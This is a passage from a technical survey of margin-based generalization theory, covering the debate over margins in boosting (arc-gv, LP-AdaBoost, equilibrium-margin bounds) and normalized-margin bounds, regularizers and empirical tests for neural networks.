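where θ₀ is the minimum margin. Constants aside, this is the square of the earlier allowance, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. Breiman argued that if the earlier bound implied that margins mattered, the new one implied more strongly that the minimum margin did.

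Breiman's algorithm arc-gv puts this into practice. It is the same as AdaBoost except for the size of each vote:

| Algorithm | Vote for a classifier with edge γ |
|---|---|
| AdaBoost | ½ ln( (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) ) |
| arc-gv | ½ ln( (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) ) − ½ ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ) |

In the second formula, ρ is the minimum margin of the combined vote up to the previous round. AdaBoost gives a tree with an edge of 0.4 a vote of 0.42. Arc-gv gives it 0.22 if the minimum margin is 0.2, and 0 if the minimum margin has already reached 0.4. As long as the edges are large enough, the minimum margin of arc-gv approaches the highest value any vote of the base classifiers can achieve.

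Breiman compared arc-gv with AdaBoost using decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv produced higher margins across the whole training set, not just at the minimum, but had a higher test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt, and noted that the bounds were greater than one in all practical cases, which left plenty of room for other influences on the error.

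Grove and Schuurmans (1998), in *Boosting in the Limit*, had taken a more direct route to the same goal. Their method, LP-AdaBoost, first runs AdaBoost to get a set of base classifiers. It then discards the votes and calculates new ones by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. The program finds the largest m for which

margin of every training example ≥ m,

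with votes that are never negative and add up to one. The minimum margins improved, but more often than not the test error got worse. Both methods use the same base classifiers, so their complexity cannot explain the difference.

*A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin* (Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2011) gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. It compares both methods on 17 data sets, once with decision stumps (trees with a single test) and once with eight-leaf trees. The linear program achieved a higher minimum margin in all 34 comparisons, but its average test error was higher in 26, the same in seven and lower in one. On one data set with eight-leaf trees, the linear program raised the minimum margin from −0.21 to −0.09 and the test error from 15.6% to 22.5%.

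A single example can determine the minimum margin, just as a single point can determine the radius of the smallest enclosing ball in kernel learning. If that example is mislabelled or very unusual, the program may have to weaken the vote on thousands of others to increase the minimum margin.

### Reyzin and Schapire's replication

The arc-gv results were harder to explain than those for LP-AdaBoost, because all the margins had improved. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees on five data sets. They ran each algorithm for 500 rounds, because the margins of arc-gv were not clearly higher after the 100 rounds Breiman used. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data, with test errors in per cent. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path through a tree.

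| Data set | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 0.77 | 0.97 | 3.46 | 7.69 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
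| Splice (DNA) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 3.18 | 3.45 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had the higher minimum margin and the higher test error on all five data sets. The difference in test error was largest on the ionosphere data, but each split had only 36 test examples, so arc-gv averaged about three mistakes compared with about one. The results on the digits data are more reliable, because each split had 5,000 test examples.

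Reyzin and Schapire attributed the higher errors to the last two columns. Breiman had tried to hold the complexity of the trees constant by fixing the number of leaves, but trees with 16 leaves can have very different shapes. Only one shape, the perfectly balanced tree, has a depth of 4, but there are about 9.7 million shapes if any depth up to the maximum of 15 is allowed. A deep tree makes some of its predictions after a long series of tests, so it can single out a few training examples. By choosing deeper trees, arc-gv had in effect used a larger class of base classifiers, and the bound grows with the size of that class.

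As further evidence, Reyzin and Schapire measured how much the individual trees overfitted. The average gap between a tree's test error and its training error was larger for arc-gv than for AdaBoost on every data set. It was 9.9 percentage points versus 8.9 on ionosphere, and 4.1 versus 3.5 on breast cancer. The individual arc-gv trees had lower test errors than AdaBoost's, even though their combined vote was less accurate. Reyzin and Schapire pointed out that more accurate trees do not necessarily produce a more accurate vote.

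The explanation fits some data sets better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the test error nearly doubled, but the average tree depth rose by only 0.06 and the gap for individual trees by only 0.1 percentage points.

Counting depth would also be unlikely to make the bound favour AdaBoost. For the class of all 16-leaf trees, ln|H| is the same for both algorithms, so the one with higher margins has the lower bound. Suppose the complexity term instead distinguished between shapes. A 16-leaf tree contains 15 tests, and the ionosphere data have 34 features, which give 6,800 possible tests with 100 thresholds per feature and two directions. Choosing 15 tests adds 15 × ln 6,800, or about 132, to ln|H|, while choosing the shape adds at most ln 9,700,000, or about 16. Even if AdaBoost used a single shape and arc-gv used all of them, arc-gv's allowance would be only about 6% larger as a result.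 The rise in the minimum margin from 0.77 to 0.97 makes it 21% smaller, so minimising the bound at the minimum margin would still select arc-gv.

Reyzin and Schapire claimed only that the results no longer qualitatively contradicted the margin theory. In their view, higher margins are desirable when everything else is equal, but trying aggressively to raise them can change other factors.

### The same comparison with decision stumps

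To test this, they needed base classifiers of fixed complexity. Every decision stump has one test and two leaves, and the stumps that the two algorithms chose overfit by nearly the same amount. If arc-gv had again produced higher margins throughout and a worse test error, that would have been evidence against the margin theory.

When it could not use deeper trees, arc-gv gave most examples smaller margins than AdaBoost did. After 100 rounds, its minimum margin was higher than AdaBoost's on three of the five data sets and slightly lower on the other two. Its average margin was much lower on all five, including 0.07 compared with AdaBoost's 0.27 on breast cancer, and 0.14 compared with 0.36 on the digits 1 and 7. Arc-gv had raised the margins of the hardest examples at the expense of the rest.

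The bound of Schapire and colleagues allows for this, because it depends on the share of examples with margins below any chosen threshold θ, not just on the minimum margin. Once θ was slightly above the minimum, AdaBoost had fewer examples with margins below θ, so its bound could be lower. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, though by at most 0.7 percentage points. With more rounds, the two algorithms' margins and test errors converged.

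Reyzin and Schapire tried other base classifiers of constant complexity, and AdaBoost had a higher average margin than arc-gv every time. They left open whether arc-gv could ever raise the whole distribution of margins without using more complex classifiers. They also suggested maximising the average or median margin instead of the minimum.

### Better functions of the margins

Some researchers had already optimised other functions of the margins with more success, and Martinez and Gray (2019) review several of these attempts in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*. Llew Mason and colleagues' algorithm DOOM (Direct Optimization of Margins) assigns a cost to each training margin and minimises the average cost. It had lower test errors than AdaBoost on most of the data sets they tried, and the size of the minimum margin was not critical. A related paper, *Boosting Algorithms as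 Gradient Descent*, notes that DOOM improved on AdaBoost even with the same base classifiers, so its gains came only from how it weighted their votes. MD-Boost, which Shen and Li published in 2010, raises the average margin while reducing the variance, and it also beat AdaBoost on many data sets. Optimising an average, unlike maximising the minimum, allows a low margin on one example in return for higher margins on others.

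Wang and colleagues looked for a bound that would make this tradeoff in the right way. For each share q of the training examples, let θ(q) be the highest threshold that leaves no more than that share below it. Their bound is

R(f) ≤ ln|H|/n + min over q of D⁻¹( q, u(θ(q)) ).

The quantity u is roughly ln n · ln|H| / (nθ²). D⁻¹(q, u) is the error rate p, at or above q, for which the KL divergence between coins with probabilities q and p equals u. The q that gives the lowest bound is the equilibrium margin error, and the threshold at that q is the equilibrium margin. Breiman's bound uses the minimum margin, which is only one of the possible choices (q = 0), so the new bound is always sharper than Breiman's. A vote with a higher equilibrium margin and a lower equilibrium margin error has a lower bound.

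Wang and colleagues checked this ranking against test errors in their comparison of AdaBoost and LP-AdaBoost. It was correct on 11 of the 12 larger data sets with stumps and on eight with eight-leaf trees. In most of the remaining cases, the two quantities gave opposite rankings, so there was no clear prediction. On the five data sets with fewer than about 1,000 examples, the ranking was correct on four with stumps but only one with trees. Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to the bound being loose for small samples and to the crude way of counting complex trees.

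Even where the ranking was right, the bound's values were far from the test errors. With stumps on the letter data, AdaBoost had an equilibrium margin of 0.20, and 80% of the training examples fell below it. Since D⁻¹(q, u) is never less than q, the bound was above 80%, while the test error was 19%.

Wang and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that minimised their bound exactly would approach the best possible vote as the sample grew. However, exact minimisation would be computationally difficult, and the theorem gives no guarantee for samples of ordinary size.

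Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, kept to the quantities in the bound of Schapire and colleagues but combined them more efficiently. Write q for the share of training examples with margins below θ, and ε for ln n · ln|H| / (nθ²). Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the three bounds are:

| Bound | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues | q + √ε |
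| Breiman | ε, with θ set to the minimum margin |
| Gao and Zhou | q + ε + √(qε) |

Suppose a voting classifier has a minimum margin of 0.1, and ε is 0.16 at θ = 0.1. Breiman's bound is then 0.16. Raising θ to 0.4 cuts ε to 0.01. If 4% of the examples have margins below 0.4, the new bound is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07. Accepting margins below θ on a few difficult examples more than halves the bound, and an algorithm that optimises only the minimum margin would miss this improvement.

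Gao and Zhou call their result a complete answer to Breiman's doubt. It answers his theoretical argument that the sharpest known bound depended on the minimum margin alone. It also fits the results with stumps, where AdaBoost had the better distribution of margins. But it does not explain the experiments with 16-leaf trees, where arc-gv had higher margins throughout. With the same class of trees, the new bound therefore favours arc-gv at every threshold.

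Gao and Zhou proved another bound that also includes the average margin and a measure of its variance. They warn against relying on the average alone, and describe three votes with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

### Raising every margin with the same trees

Both sides in this dispute could point to something else that had changed along with the margins, since arc-gv used deeper trees and LP-AdaBoost lowered most margins to raise the minimum. Wang and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, which was to keep the same trees and look for new votes that improved some margins without reducing any. They expected such a vote to have a lower test error, but doubted that one would usually exist, because AdaBoost's margins were already good.

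Martinez and Gray carried out a test of this kind. They took the trees and margins from AdaBoost and used linear programming to find the largest ξ ≥ 0 for which

new margin of example i ≥ old margin of example i + ξ, for every i,

again with votes that are never negative and add up to one. If ξ is above zero, the minimum, average, median and every other percentile of the margins all rise. The trees are the same, so the depth and the number of leaves cannot change.

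In one example, they combined 500 trees with 16 leaves each on a data set of Australian credit applications. The program raised every margin by at least 0.03, but the test error rose from 11.06% to 14.42%. The equilibrium margin increased from 0.24 to 0.28 and the share of examples below it fell from 52% to 41%, so the bound of Wang and colleagues was lower for the worse classifier. In another example, using 750 four-leaf trees on the ionosphere data, every margin also rose by at least 0.03, but the test error fell from 6.60% to 5.66%.

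Neither example is strong evidence by itself. With 30% of the data held out for testing, the credit figures correspond to 23 and 30 mistakes on 208 examples, and the ionosphere figures to 7 and 6 mistakes on 106.

Martinez and Gray then ran the program on 20 data sets with 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 trees. With stumps, it rarely improved on AdaBoost's margins, as Wang and colleagues had expected, and the test errors were equal in 76 of the 80 comparisons. With four-leaf trees, the new votes had a lower test error in 14 comparisons, a higher one in 11 and the same one in 55. Many of these ties mean little, because the margins had barely changed. Of the 40 comparisons where the program measurably raised every margin, the error fell in 13, rose in seven and stayed the same in 20.

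These results are more favourable to large margins than the paper's discussion, which describes worse performance as the more common outcome. With 1,000 trees, six data sets improved and two got worse. The clearest evidence against large margins comes from TwoNorm, an artificial data set with 3,000 test examples. The program raised every margin there at all four ensemble sizes, and the error rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points each time.

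Martinez and Gray do not dispute the theorem, but they conclude that the margin theory goes further than the theorem justifies, and that something other than margins must also affect the error of a vote. They do not identify it, but one possible factor is the number of trees that still have a vote. The new solution for the credit data used only 94 of the 500 trees, and averaging over fewer trees may make the result less stable. The margin bound does not depend on the number of trees, which had been one of its advantages.

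### The limits of sharper margin bounds

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, showed that better proofs could remove only a little of the slack in these bounds, as long as the bounds use just the margins, the sample size and the number of base classifiers. They constructed problems on which some vote has a margin of at least θ on nearly all the training examples, but every learning algorithm has a substantial chance of producing a classifier with an error close to Gao and Zhou's bound.

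In the simplest version, one input is very common and the others are so rare that most never appear in the sample. Each rare input has a fixed label, chosen at random, so an algorithm can only guess the labels it has not seen. With roughly ln|H|/θ² rare inputs, some vote can fit any labels in the sample with a margin of θ, but the unseen labels cause an error of about ln|H|/(nθ²). This matches Gao and Zhou's bound for q = 0 except for a factor of ln n. A second construction closes that gap by showing that, for some problems, at least one vote with large margins has an error about as high as the bound.

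Grønlund and colleagues suggest that a provably tight bound is a natural objective for a new boosting algorithm, because minimising a loose one may mean minimising the wrong function. But their lower bound concerns the hardest problems that fit the given margins. It rules out a much sharper formula that uses the same quantities and holds for every source of data. The credit and ionosphere data may be much easier than those problems, and the bound may then still overestimate the error of one vote by far more than that of another. Grønlund and colleagues also say that their result may encourage researchers to look for quantities other than margins.

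Theorists have since closed most of the remaining gap. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) proves a more refined margin bound and, as its title indicates, questions whether margins alone can explain gradient boosting. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first bound that is asymptotically tight in the number of base classifiers, the margin, the share of examples that reach it, the sample size and the failure probability.

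Better bounds have also led to a new algorithm that does not work by pushing the margins higher. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) uses a sharper bound to analyse a simple majority vote among three large-margin classifiers. The vote's expected error matches the theoretical lower limit for turning weak classifiers into a strong one.

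## Controlling norms and margins in neural networks

A neural network that classifies images gives each label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. Its margin on a training example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. Unlike a voting margin, which is a share of the vote and so cannot exceed 1, this margin can grow without limit as the weights get larger. One therefore has to divide it by some measure of the size of the weights, as with a linear classifier.

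### Why the margin needs a norm

In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Doubling every weight in a five-layer network therefore multiplies the scores and margins by 2⁵ = 32 without changing the predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes the same point by rescaling only the top layer.

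Ordinary training also increases the weights. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the margins grow, so the optimiser can still reduce the loss by increasing them even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

The sum of the squared weights might seem the natural thing to divide by, but it can change when the network does not. Take a network with one hidden unit and a single number x as its input:

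f(x) = v × max(0, wx).

With w = v = 1, the squared weights add up to 2. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives exactly the same function, but now the sum is 100.01. More generally, suppose that two successive ReLU layers have weights of total length a and b. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α changes the sum of squares from a² + b² to

α²a² + b²/α².

If two layers have lengths a and b, then for a fixed product ab, the sum of squares a² + b² is smallest when the lengths are equal, where it equals 2ab. An optimiser that penalises the sum of squares can therefore reduce the penalty by rescaling the layers to equal lengths, without changing any predictions. This rescaling leaves the product ab unchanged, which is why norms for neural networks usually multiply the layers' sizes.

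One also has to choose a norm to measure the size of each layer. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Because ReLU never moves two points further apart, the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.

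The product of the layers' spectral norms may be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 100. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but notes that it can be overly conservative.

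### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that divides the margin by the product of the spectral norms and a correction factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with L layers and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · S · ln W / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ),

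where Õ hides constants and logarithms, and S is the spectral complexity:

S = ( ρ₁s₁ × ρ₂s₂ × … × ρ_L s_L ) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ‖X‖ | Square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all n training inputs |
| W | Largest number of units in any layer, counting the input |
| ρᵢ | Lipschitz constant of the function that follows layer i's weights (1 for ReLU) |
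| sᵢ | Spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix |
| bᵢ | Sum of the lengths of the rows of that matrix, after subtracting a reference matrix fixed in advance |

The reference matrix can be zero for a plain network, but the identity matrix is a better choice for a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is large when a layer stretches many directions by similar amounts. If the reference matrix is zero, the ratio is 1,000 for a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, but at most about 32 for a matrix of that size whose outputs all lie along one direction. If all L layers have the same ratio, the correction factor grows as L^(3/2), while the product of spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth.

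When the references are zero, multiplying a layer by α multiplies both the margin and S by α, so the bound does not change. With a nonzero reference, rescaling a layer can change the bound, because the layer's distance from the reference does not generally scale by α.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalised margin by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random labels, which it could only memorise. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The weights kept growing during training, but the normalised margins stabilised. They called the normalised margin "strongly predictive" of performance on new data.

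They also tried weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, but it had no visible effect on the normalised margins. They left designing a regulariser that would raise these margins as an open problem.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones is an extreme test. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether generalisation measures could rank the networks that practitioners choose between. They varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. Using three values for each, they trained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Four more repetitions and a run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000.

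Training stopped when a network's loss reached a fixed low value, because otherwise the training loss could have predicted which networks did better. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so differences in the generalisation gap were almost the same as differences in risk.

Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 complexity measures for each network and compared how each measure ranked the networks with their ranking by generalisation gap. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly. A measure can score fairly well just by detecting one influential setting. For example, a measure that recorded only a network's depth would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which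 reduced that measure's score to 0.11.

The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10. A negative number means that the networks with higher complexity tended to overfit less.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over single settings | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, zero reference | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.72 |
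| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The spectral bound in the table is similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues. Its score of −0.54 on CIFAR-10 means that it put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order, and its score on SVHN was worse, at −0.62. Measuring each layer's distance from its initial weights instead of from zero lowered the CIFAR-10 score to −0.58.

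Depth accounts for much of this failure. Deeper networks nearly always had a smaller generalisation gap in this study, but every extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduced overfitting while the norms grew. Choosing among these networks by minimising the spectral bound would therefore have favoured shallow networks with little dropout, which tended to be worse.

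The path norm did better, and measures of sharpness did best. The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and adds up the squares of these products, so it doesn't change when one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive constant and the next layer's are divided by it.

These are still correlations. Jiang and colleagues considered a more direct test, adding a measure to the training loss to see whether the network improves, but rejected it for two reasons. First, the extra term changes the loss landscape and can make optimisation harder, and if the optimiser then fails to lower the measure, the experiment cannot show the measure's effect. Second, the optimiser may already keep the measure low without a penalty. Researchers cannot simply switch off this implicit regularisation, so an explicit penalty may add nothing even if the measure does affect overfitting.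 In the weight decay experiment of Bartlett and colleagues, the penalty left normalised margins unchanged, so the experiment could not show what larger margins would do.

The study covered only fairly small convolutional networks for image classification. Jiang and colleagues describe comparing one setting at a time as only a small step towards finding causes, since changing the learning rate, for instance, alters many properties of a network besides its norm.

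### Setting the margin directly

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, found a way to set the margin itself. Their recipe for a ReLU network has three steps:

1. Rescale every training input to the same length. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so its length becomes √784 = 28.
2. Replace the usual loss with a squared loss whose target is α for the correct label and 0 for the others. If this loss reaches zero, every training example has a margin of exactly α.
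3. After each training step, rescale every layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm.

Because the Frobenius norms are fixed, the optimiser can no longer raise the margins by enlarging the weights, and α determines the margin divided by the product of those norms. α controls the spectrally normalised margin only loosely, because matrices with the same Frobenius norm can have different spectral norms.

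Farhang and colleagues first reproduced the earlier finding about random labels. They trained five-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST digits without fixing the norms, with a target of α = 1 for true labels and α = 10 for random ones. After spectral normalisation, the network trained on true labels had the larger margins. They then trained two more networks with fixed norms and raised the target for random labels to α = 100. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalised margins, although its test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, and the other network's was 81%.

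The theorem is still correct. No network can predict random labels better than chance, so a valid bound for the network trained on them must be at least about 90%. The other network had smaller normalised margins, so its bound should be at least as high, although it misclassified only 19% of the test images. Its bound therefore exceeds its test error by at least about 71 percentage points, a far larger gap than for the network trained on random labels.

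To address the objection that the two networks had learned different tasks, Farhang and colleagues also trained "twin" networks on the same 500 correctly labelled digits, with the same target margin. One twin also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. The twins had nearly the same normalised margins on the 500 shared images, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. A uniform bound on test error covers any network, including one trained partly on other data, so a uniform bound that depended only on these margins would have to be at least 65% for both twins.

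Farhang and colleagues also compared twin networks, but without random labels. They drew random weights until a network correctly classified five images of the digits 0 and 1. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those images, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each network width. At some widths, the two groups' average test accuracies differed significantly even though their margins and norms were almost identical. The method used to find the weights therefore affected the risk in a way the normalised margin did not measure.

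### When a larger margin helped

In a more ordinary setting, the same researchers trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits and found that larger normalised margins did improve test accuracy. This held whether they varied the size of the initial weights with a fixed target margin, varied the target with the weights free to grow, or used the full recipe to vary the normalised margin directly. The three accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the target margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms.

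This also helps explain an earlier finding that very large initial weights can reduce a network's test accuracy to chance. If the weights stay large while the target margin remains 1, the normalised margin is small.

Farhang and colleagues explain the effect with a model of very wide networks. If the weights are random, the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Suppose we keep only the functions that fit the training labels with margin γ, and average the predictions of m of them. The result at a new input has a normal distribution with

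mean γC₁ and variance σ^(2L) C₂ / m,

where σ sets the scale of the weights, L is the number of layers, and C₁ and C₂ depend only on the data and the depth. The mean is what the training examples imply about the new input, and the variance is random noise. With a small normalised margin γ/σ^L, the noise can easily change the predicted label.

Under this model, averaging 100 networks should have the same effect as making the normalised margin ten times as large, because it reduces the typical size of the noise to a tenth. Farhang and colleagues trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones and found that averages of many small-margin networks matched the accuracy of individual large-margin networks. The model also implies that increasing γ stops improving accuracy once the noise is negligible, because a larger γ then multiplies the mean without changing its sign, and the predicted label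 stays the same.

The model describes typical networks that fit the training data, whereas a uniform bound has to cover every such network. The twin trained on 1,000 random labels was chosen to be atypical, so the model gives no reason to expect the twin's large margins to make it accurate.

The original comparison of true and random labels could not show whether training for larger margins would make a network more accurate. The reversal is a case of causal Goodhart, because raising the margins did not correct the labels. But when the data and the training method were held fixed, increasing a small margin did reduce the error. A measure may therefore be useful for adjusting one training procedure even if it cannot rank networks from different procedures.

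### Larger margins for rare classes

Many real data sets contain thousands of examples of some classes and only a few of others, and networks often do badly on the rare ones. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) used a margin bound to work out how large a margin each class should have when every class matters equally.

Their bound limits the error on class j, apart from a smaller term, by a constant times

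(1/γⱼ) × √(C/nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of training examples in the class, γⱼ is the smallest margin among them, and C measures the complexity of the network class. With two classes, moving the decision boundary towards one of them reduces its margin and increases the other's by the same amount. The total γ₁ + γ₂ is fixed, so the best position of the boundary minimises

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each margin should be proportional to nⱼ^(−1/4). A class with 100 examples should have a margin about 3.2 times as large as one with 10,000.

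The complexity C is usually the loosest part of a bound for neural networks, but here it multiplies both terms equally and so does not affect where the minimum lies. The exponent is less certain. Cao and colleagues note that a sharper type of bound, in which error falls in proportion to 1/n, would give −1/3 instead of −1/4.

To apply the rule, they subtract a margin proportional to nⱼ^(−1/4) from the score of the correct label before calculating the cross-entropy loss. They also fix the lengths of the final layer's inputs and weight vectors, so the network cannot meet the requirement by scaling up its scores. A separate change to the training schedule gives rare classes more weight, but only late in training. The table shows the effect of each change on iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 training images of 8,142 species.

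| Loss | Schedule | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 42.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Late reweighting | 36.3 |
| Class-dependent margins | Ordinary | 35.4 |
| Class-dependent margins | Late reweighting | 32.0 |

The margins reduced the error by 7.4 percentage points with the ordinary schedule and by 4.3 with the new one. The best earlier method had an error of 38.9%.

Another comparison shows how much of the gain comes from varying the margins by class, as derived from the bound. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 100 times as many images as the other five, late reweighting gave an error of 27.7% with the same margin for every class and 23.1% with class-dependent margins. When class sizes fell gradually over the same range, the errors were 24.9% and 23.0%.

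Error on the frequent classes may rise. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative examples from a set of film reviews and trained a network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Compared with ordinary training, their full method reduced the error on negative reviews from 70.8% to 30.8% but raised the error on positive reviews from 2.9% to 4.9%. This trade-off is worthwhile only if both classes matter equally, as the bound assumes.

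### Margins at every layer

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin*, changed the definition of the margin instead. For a linear classifier, the margin is the smallest shift of the input that makes the prediction wrong. Their all-layer margin allows a shift at the output of every layer, measured relative to the length of that layer's input. It is the smallest combined size of these shifts that makes the network misclassify the example:

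m(x) = min √( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖² ), subject to a wrong prediction.

For networks that fit all the training data, Wei and Ma bound the risk, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, by

( C₁ + … + C_L ) / √n × √( average of 1/m(x)² over the training examples ),

where Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i. The layers' complexities now add up instead of multiplying, which removes the explicit exponential dependence on depth. The average also makes the bound less sensitive to a single difficult example than one based on the minimum margin.

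The training method alternates between searching for small shifts inside the network that would cause errors and adjusting the weights to withstand them. Wei and Ma applied it to wide residual networks on CIFAR images. It improved accuracy over strong baselines on both ordinary images and adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. They point out that the all-layer margin can also be seen as a measure of sharpness, so the improvement is not evidence for margin theory alone.

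Ma, who co-wrote both this work and the study of rare classes, cited them in a talk as evidence that "tighter bounds lead to better empirical results". The results support using bounds to design regularisers, but they are weaker evidence that tightness caused the improvement. The rule for rare classes would be the same even if C were a million times too large. With support vector machines, Chung and colleagues had found that tighter bounds led to worse choices of settings.

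The spectral bound also suggests regularisers, such as limiting each layer's spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues mention that Moustapha Cisse and colleagues had already regularised the Lipschitz constant successfully in a 2017 paper on adversarial examples. The Lipschitz constant is close to what that paper aims to control, because a network whose output changes little when its input changes is harder to attack.

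Another possible target is the stable rank, which is a layer's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It appears in a bound that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* presents alongside the related bound of Bartlett and colleagues. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a measure based on the ratio of these two norms ranked networks in the right direction when only batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay varied, but its rank correlation was −0.90 when only depth varied. It is therefore more promising as a penalty for a network of fixed depth than as a way to choose the depth.

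### A complexity measure that learns from its mistakes

All these regularisers use a formula that stays fixed during training, so nothing corrects the optimiser if it lowers the measure without reducing overfitting. *Neural Complexity Measures* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) replaces the formula with a second neural network that learns to predict the generalisation gap. Its inputs are the labelled training examples, some unlabelled held-out examples, and the main network's predictions for both.

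The network in training minimises

training loss + λ × predicted gap,

where λ rises from 0 to 1. If the prediction were always exact, the total with λ = 1 would be the true risk. The true gap is the same "ideal penalty" that Arlot and Massart used to analyse regression.

During training, the method stores snapshots of the network's predictions with its generalisation gap, measured on held-out data, and uses them to retrain the gap predictor. If minimising the predicted gap has produced a network that still overfits, the predictor learns from that example. Jiang and colleagues raised the concern that a measure may correlate with the gap without affecting it, and Lee and colleagues present this feedback as an answer. For a single data set, they create many practice tasks by repeatedly splitting the training data into one part for training and another for measuring the gap.

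They also prove a probabilistic bound based on the predictor's past errors, but it assumes that new networks come from the same distribution as the networks used to measure those errors. Minimising the predicted gap changes the distribution of new networks. Retraining the predictor helps it adjust to this change, but does not provide the guarantee of a uniform bound.

On image data, Lee and colleagues compared their method with plain cross-entropy and three common regularisers: a penalty on squared weights, label smoothing and mixup. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, without image augmentation.

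| Data set | Cross-entropy alone | Best common regulariser | Learned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| KMNIST | 91.1 | 91.4 | 96.3 |
| SVHN | 93.2 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The learned measure did best on four of the five data sets, with a large gain on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, its advantage over mixup was within the margin of error.

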